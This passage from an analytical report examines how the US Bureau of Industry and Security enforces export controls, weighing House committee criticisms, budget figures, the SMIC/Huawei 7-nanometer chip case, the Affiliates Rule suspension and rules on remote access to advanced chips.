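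Prosecutors were already winning some of these cases in 2023. Axelrod told the committee that Jonathan Soong, an employee of a NASA contractor, had admitted willfully exporting aeronautics software to a Beijing university on the Entity List and received 20 months in prison. A few convictions don't show that the test is easy to meet, because prosecutors choose cases they expect to win. But the staff did not discuss the risk that loosening it could send people to prison for misreading the rules, which is much harder to justify than fining their employers. Export Compliance Daily reported that Cinelli had warned Mast's subcommittee about rules so convoluted that "you need a technical person, an economist and a lawyer" to apply them.

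A "knowing" violation can bring a higher civil penalty, and under the regulations a company "knows" if it is aware of a high probability that a violation will occur. That could cover a company that sees warning signs about a buyer and ships anyway without asking questions. BIS told the Senate investigators that it had never brought a case on that basis. Doing so would have addressed part of the staff's complaint without a change in the law.

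In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved bills to extend the time limit for bringing export cases, put more officers abroad and modernize BIS's computers. The summary in Govly's *Markup on Various Measures* (2026) mentions no change to the willfulness test.

### Money or culture

Wolf told Mast's subcommittee in May 2023 that Congress should at least double, and perhaps quadruple, BIS's budget. He wanted more data analysts and investigators, and an office to measure whether export controls work, because too many decisions rested on "gut and anecdote and partial data". Jason Crow, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, agreed that staffing had not kept up with the work Congress had given the bureau.

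McCaul's staff accepted that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had badly outdated technology and too few China specialists. A former official told them that the bureau had employed one person proficient in Mandarin. But they blamed BIS for not prioritizing such hires and for requesting too little money. They pointed out that Congress had given it $22.1 million in 2022 for temporary staff. But that money was for the extra work caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so it is a poor test of whether BIS would have hired Mandarin speakers if it could.

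The staff proposed letting BIS charge fees for some licenses, such as those for adversary countries or listed companies, and spend the money on enforcement. But they also proposed refusing nearly every sale to listed companies, which would leave few applications to charge for.

The Senate investigators, whose main subject was American chips in Russian weapons, put much more weight on money. They found that funding for BIS's core export control work had barely changed since 2010 after adjusting for inflation, and that its total budget of $191 million was less than the cost of two fighter jets. BIS had eleven export control officers abroad, and a traveling team visited countries outside their territories every two or three years. In fiscal 2022 and 2023 combined, BIS made five checks in Armenia for diversion to Russia and none in Georgia. Yet four large American chipmakers exported nearly twelve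 times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021.

BIS's main computer systems dated from 2006. A licensing officer who typed "Inc." could miss a company listed as "Incorporated", and investigators could not search the text of documents in their own case files. BIS officials estimated that fixing the technology would cost $100 million.

But the investigators also criticized BIS's choices. The bureau left companies to design their own compliance programs, and in more than two years it reviewed those of only four semiconductor-related firms. In January 2024 Axelrod had said bigger fines were coming, but eleven months later BIS had announced none. The report, by Senate Democrats, thus partly supported McCaul's view that the bureau was too gentle with business. The support was not independent on every point, because the investigators' source for the shortage of Mandarin speakers was McCaul's own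 staff.

BIS's experience in China also suggests that a lack of money was only part of the problem. Its inspectors regained access after BIS changed a policy, and a bigger budget could not have raised the number of officers allowed under the 2004 agreement. In Armenia and Georgia, however, BIS mostly needed more staff and travel funding.

Trump's appointees have since sought more money themselves, requesting $303 million for fiscal 2026, partly to hire nearly 200 new enforcement agents, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Congress provided $235 million, and the administration then asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, as Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* reports. Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle (*FY27 BIS Budget*).

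| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | Not available | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 11 | 25 | 65 |

The figure of 25 officials overseas may refer to funded posts rather than filled ones. In February 2026, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that heard Peters, still put the number of officers doing checks abroad at eleven.

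Kessler also told the committee that penalties had been "anemic" before Trump returned to office, and that they had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Starting from 2024 makes the increase look much larger, because the Seagate case alone had brought $300 million in 2023. Peters described the Applied Materials penalty as the second-largest of its kind, which suggests that the Biden-era Seagate fine was still the largest. Kessler's predecessors may also deserve some of the credit for the later cases, since they had told the Senate investigators in 2024 that larger fines were being prepared.

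Relying on fines to cover the cost of enforcement is risky because a single settlement can account for most of a year's penalties. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House appropriations subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). In fiscal 2025, the enforcement unit brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution on funding of $87 million. The $16 million in BIS penalties for 2024 would have covered less than a fifth of that funding.

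Kamlager-Dove welcomed the larger budget for 2026 but argued that the administration was undermining enforcement in other ways. She accused BIS of gutting the office that works with foreign governments, ending regular training for exporters and canceling its yearly conference on the rules (Office of Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). She is a political opponent of the administration, but the cuts she described would make the new money less effective, because an officer covering several countries depends on local authorities for help and BIS depends on exporters to notice a suspicious buyer before the goods leave.

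## What the committee asked for on semiconductors, and what was done

In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with an SMIC processor more advanced than BIS's policies should have allowed. McCaul, who had complained about both licensing and enforcement, saw it as proof that BIS had written weak rules and then failed to enforce them. The bureau's leaders thought the chip was less of an achievement than it looked, and pointed to the broad new controls they had placed on China's whole chip industry.

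### Two special license policies

SMIC, a contract chipmaker, manufactures chips that other companies design. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing in nanometers, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's staff, BIS's original policy for SMIC presumed denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers or below.

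That wording covered very little. Chipmakers use much of the same equipment for several generations of chips, so a machine that helps make 7-nanometer chips can usually make 28-nanometer ones too, and is not uniquely required for either. McCaul and Marco Rubio, then a senator, wrote to the Commerce Department about the SMIC listing in December 2020. In a later letter, McCaul (2024) recalled warning that the test might produce few restrictions or none.

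A rule based on what a machine could produce would have covered equipment used for both older and more advanced chips. Raising the threshold from 10 to 16 nanometers would also have covered the generation in which chipmakers learn to build the upright, fin-shaped transistors that 7-nanometer chips depend on. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted roughly that threshold for all of China, and in 2024 it confirmed that the threshold applied to SMIC's license applications.

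For Huawei, which BIS had listed in May 2019, the presumption of denial covered only items that could support 5G. American companies could still apply to sell it 4G phone chips with some hope of approval. McCaul's staff repeated speculation that only Qualcomm had a license for those chips, which would have given it a monopoly, but they could not check this without the licensing records.

### The 7-nanometer phone

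Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on August 29, 2023. The phone worked on 5G networks and had a 7-nanometer SMIC processor, so it seemed to defeat both policies at once. On September 14 McCaul, three other House committee chairs and six more Republicans wrote to Estevez. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Leads House Chairs Urging Action Against Huawei and SMIC* (2023) sets out their demands:

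- full blocking sanctions on both companies, which would cut them off from the American financial system
- a ban on importing SMIC's chips, particularly those that pose a security risk
- Entity List restrictions on all of the companies' subsidiaries, including on foreign-made goods
- refusal of every license for Huawei and for businesses it had sold, such as Honor
- refusal of every license for SMIC, not only those for chips below 14 nanometers
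- cancellation of all existing licenses for the two companies
- criminal charges against their executives

BIS could not have done all of this itself, because the Treasury runs blocking sanctions and the Justice Department brings criminal charges. The signers also wrote that the reports "suggest a violation" of the export rules, but a few lines later they treated the violation as a fact.

SMIC could have broken the rules even if it bought all its machines legally. Under the 2020 policy, it could buy much of the equipment it needed. But since August 2020 the foreign direct product rule had also covered chips made abroad for Huawei, so SMIC would have violated it by making Huawei's processor without a license on American equipment that triggered the rule.

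At the hearing on March 21, 2024, McCaul asked Estevez whether SMIC had violated the controls. "Potentially, yes," Estevez replied. He also told the members, "We'll assume that it was SMIC," according to Bloomberg Law's *SMIC 'Potentially' Broke Law If It Made Huawei Chip, US Says* (2024). He would not say whether BIS was investigating.

Estevez did not expect SMIC's success to last. Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC 'Potentially' Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says* reported that he called its method a "low yield process", meaning that many of the chips on each silicon wafer are defective. He thought no commercial company could sustain it. He also said that SMIC had obtained its tools before BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, and that the tools would "ossify over time".

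There is some reason to expect that. Americans have needed a license to support China's advanced chip factories since October 2022, and complicated machines wear out without expert maintenance. But McCaul's staff cited an estimate that the Chinese government had spent $322 billion on semiconductors, and a government that badly wants its own chips may accept a lot of waste at SMIC that an ordinary commercial company would not. The age of the tools also doesn't affect whether SMIC could use them for Huawei.

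The chairs had asked BIS to revoke all licenses involving Huawei. Between the start of 2024 and July, BIS revoked eight. It did not describe them, so it is hard to know how much Huawei lost.

McCaul wrote to Estevez again on November 4, 2024, the day before the presidential election. By then BIS had a presumption of denial for license applications involving SMIC South, the company's most advanced production line, but McCaul complained that the rest of SMIC faced few restrictions. He cited a report that a bridge for moving silicon wafers connected SMIC South to an unrestricted plant. BIS could therefore refuse a machine for SMIC South but approve it for the connected plant.

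McCaul wanted BIS to inspect every SMIC plant at once, and to pause all of the company's licenses if China refused. Since China had to consent to any inspection, he was probably asking for a pause in practice. A Commerce spokesperson promised only to "respond through the appropriate channels", according to Export Compliance Daily's *McCaul Seeks Probe of SMIC's Compliance With US Export Controls*. House appropriators had already gone further, proposing legislation that called on BIS to rescind every license to sell to SMIC or Huawei.

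McCaul called SMIC South's progress a "smoking gun" for violations. But in the same letter he suggested that BIS had probably approved enough licenses for SMIC to stockpile everything it needed. If so, the 7-nanometer chips are better evidence of a bad policy than of broken license terms. The wafer bridge is a better argument because it doesn't require proof that anyone has cheated yet. McCaul also cited analysts who thought SMIC might soon make more than a million AI chips for Huawei. If that forecast proved correct, it would be hard to reconcile with Estevez's view that the process was barely workable.

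### BIS's "scalpel"

Kendler told the committee in December 2023 that BIS took a "scalpel approach", restricting key technologies without interfering unduly with ordinary trade. Her main example was the chip rules that BIS issued in October 2022 and updated a year later.

In 2022 BIS began requiring licenses to send China the chips that train and run advanced AI systems, including chips made abroad with American technology. It did the same for chips and other items bound for Chinese supercomputers. It also restricted important machines for making advanced chips. Any item under its jurisdiction needed a license if it was going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, and Americans needed a license to help those factories. To stop China from replacing the foreign machines with its own, BIS also restricted supplies for Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment.

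The second set of rules closed some of the gaps in the first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, set a limit on performance density, or computing power relative to the size of the chip. This made it harder to get around the overall performance limit with smaller chips. Chinese companies also needed a license when they bought restricted chips through foreign branches. The bureau added to the list of controlled machines and extended those controls to 22 other countries under US arms embargoes.

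The 2022 controls covered every advanced chip factory in China. BIS argued that country-wide limits based on technology would last longer than decisions about particular companies. This is plausible, because a factory cannot escape country-wide limits by changing its name. McCaul's staff objected that BIS had taken too long, writing that it imposed the controls only after American technology had turned up in China's hypersonic weapons program.

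Kendler's evidence that the rules were working was mixed. She noted that SMIC had removed 14-nanometer manufacturing from the services listed on its website. But she testified more than three months after Huawei began selling a 7-nanometer SMIC chip, so the change to the website was weak evidence. She was more persuasive in noting that China's only maker of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, had made no major advance beyond 90 nanometers. SMIC therefore still depended on imported machines for its most advanced work, and controls on those machines could hurt it.

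### Subsidiaries of listed companies

McCaul's staff complained that BIS usually put individual companies on the Entity List and left out the rest of the corporate group. SenseTime, which sells AI surveillance equipment, told investors that its listing had not materially harmed it, and its lawyer concluded that the restrictions applied only to its Beijing unit. After BIS listed Inspur, a server maker, some American companies reportedly planned to keep supplying its subsidiaries. The staff wanted each listing to cover the whole group, or at least every company in which a listed firm owned half or more, as the Treasury's 50 percent rule already did for its sanctions.

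The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a 50 percent rule, called the Affiliates Rule, in September 2025. The rule automatically applies the restrictions on listed firms to any company in which they own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly (BIS, 2025). BIS adds the listed firms' shares together, so two firms with 25 percent each are enough.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, after Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) reports that China agreed in exchange to suspend new export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons makers need.

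The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. BIS gave no reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. China made a matching move days later, extending by two months its suspension of a 2025 ban on exports of dual-use goods to 16 American organizations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

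McCaul's staff had feared that trade would take priority over export controls as long as Commerce ran the controls. That happened here, but it was part of a deal between two presidents, so moving BIS to another department would probably not have preserved the rule.

Even in force, the rule would not cover Honor, one of the staff's own examples, because Huawei sold the company and no longer has an ownership stake that would bring it under the restrictions. Exporters would also have to trace the owners of their Chinese customers, and the staff noted that Chinese authorities had been cutting off foreign access to company registration databases. The rule would not make BIS list new corporate groups any faster, either. The staff complained that BIS had taken nearly two years to list YMTC, a state-owned memory chipmaker, after McCaul first asked.

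The suspension matters less for the most advanced chips, because the 2023 rules already require a license for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026 to clear up doubts about whether that requirement still applied, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can rent time on one in someone else's data center. McCaul's staff cited reports that SenseTime and iFlytek, two AI companies on the Entity List, were using cloud providers to do this. They wanted BIS to require licenses for cloud services and to prohibit those services for companies on the list. BIS had little to enforce at the time because it had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network fell outside the export regulations, according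 to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS narrowed that gap on November 19, 2026, nearly three years after the committee's report. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires an exporter to get a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if it knows the center will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Data centers that already serve such customers at that scale have 90 days to get a license. BIS exempted the commercial recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

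The rule is narrower than what the committee staff had asked for. It controls the chips that go into data centers, not the cloud service, and BIS reviews applications case by case. Chinese companies, including those on the Entity List, can still rent smaller amounts of computing power. Because the rule depends on an export, it also does not clearly cover data centers inside the United States.

Congress has done less. In June 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's China committee, introduced the Cloud Security Act. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but not require them to.

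The new rule is also poor evidence that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) itself had become stricter. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

Although renting chips became harder, BIS loosened its policy on selling some of them to China in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable or less advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. McCaul's staff had wanted the opposite. The records that Mast released in November show that BIS approved AI chip sales to China in large numbers.

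### Zero technologies or forty-six

ECRA requires the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Congress adopted this requirement in exchange for dropping a proposal to let the government's foreign investment committee review American companies' joint ventures abroad. McCaul's staff therefore thought it a serious failure that, five years later, BIS had identified no foundational technologies.

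Five days after McCaul published the report, Kendler testified that BIS had identified 46 technologies under the same section of the law. Both numbers can be right, because all 46 could be emerging technologies rather than foundational ones. As the staff used the terms, an emerging technology is new and has never been on the Commerce Control List, while a foundational technology was removed from the list and may need to go back on it. BIS had stopped using the two labels and counted both kinds together as "Section 1758 technologies". Kendler's examples included two materials for advanced semiconductors and software for designing chips with a new kind of transistor.

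The United States controlled 45 of the 46 jointly with other countries. Kendler presented this as a strength, since ECRA describes multilateral controls as the most effective kind. The staff considered it a weakness, because countries can take several years to agree on a control, and by then the technology has already emerged.

Neither number reflects much of BIS's work on chip rules. The United States imposed the October 2022 controls on its own, so they must be almost entirely missing from a list on which 45 of the 46 entries are multilateral. Judging the bureau by its "zero" therefore overlooks the most important controls it issued in those years.

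The staff's call for a review of EAR99 items addressed the same gap, because a technology that BIS has not put on the control list stays in that category. The staff quoted Lam Research, which makes advanced chipmaking machines, telling investors in 2020 that it needed no licenses "to sell anything in China". They also noted that in 2015 BIS had removed controls on sales to China of certain chipmaking tools, including some for lithography. The year before, China had created a $150 billion fund to build chip factories.

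These examples support the staff's argument that BIS had removed controls on technology it later needed to control. The 2022 and 2023 rules brought important chips and machines back under control, but BIS chose them product by product instead of reviewing the whole category. The staff offered no test for separating the sensitive items from the vast number of ordinary goods in that category.

### Allies and competitors

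BIS's objection to acting alone also applies to chipmaking machines, since a Chinese factory may be able to buy Japanese or Dutch ones instead. The American company that loses the sale has less money to develop its next model, and BIS warned in 2024 that such losses could erode the industrial base on which American military strength depends. Foreign companies make many kinds of chipmaking equipment, but few could have replaced Nvidia as a supplier of the most advanced AI chips, so the risk was lower for those chips.

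McCaul's staff favored export control agreements with a small number of allies. The main international body for dual-use controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and any one of them can block a new control. The staff preferred the model of CoCom, a Cold War committee whose members could veto one another's sales of controlled technology to the Soviet Union. They wanted the agreements to cover AI, quantum technology and biotechnology as well as chips, ideally with the same legal requirements in every country.

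There was already a precedent in January 2023, when the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to align their controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. The deal came three months after the United States imposed its own controls in October 2022, which suggests that acting first does not always leave only American companies at a disadvantage. But Trump's first administration had reportedly lobbied the Dutch for years, so the October 2022 controls may not be the only reason for the deal.

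By late 2026 BIS was also pressuring other countries. The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, though American-owned buyers can qualify for an exemption. BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

China can also apply pressure through export controls. Kendler told the committee in 2023 that China had restricted exports of gallium, germanium and graphite, apparently in retaliation for earlier American controls. Two years later, the United States suspended the ownership rule, partly because of China's controls on rare earths.
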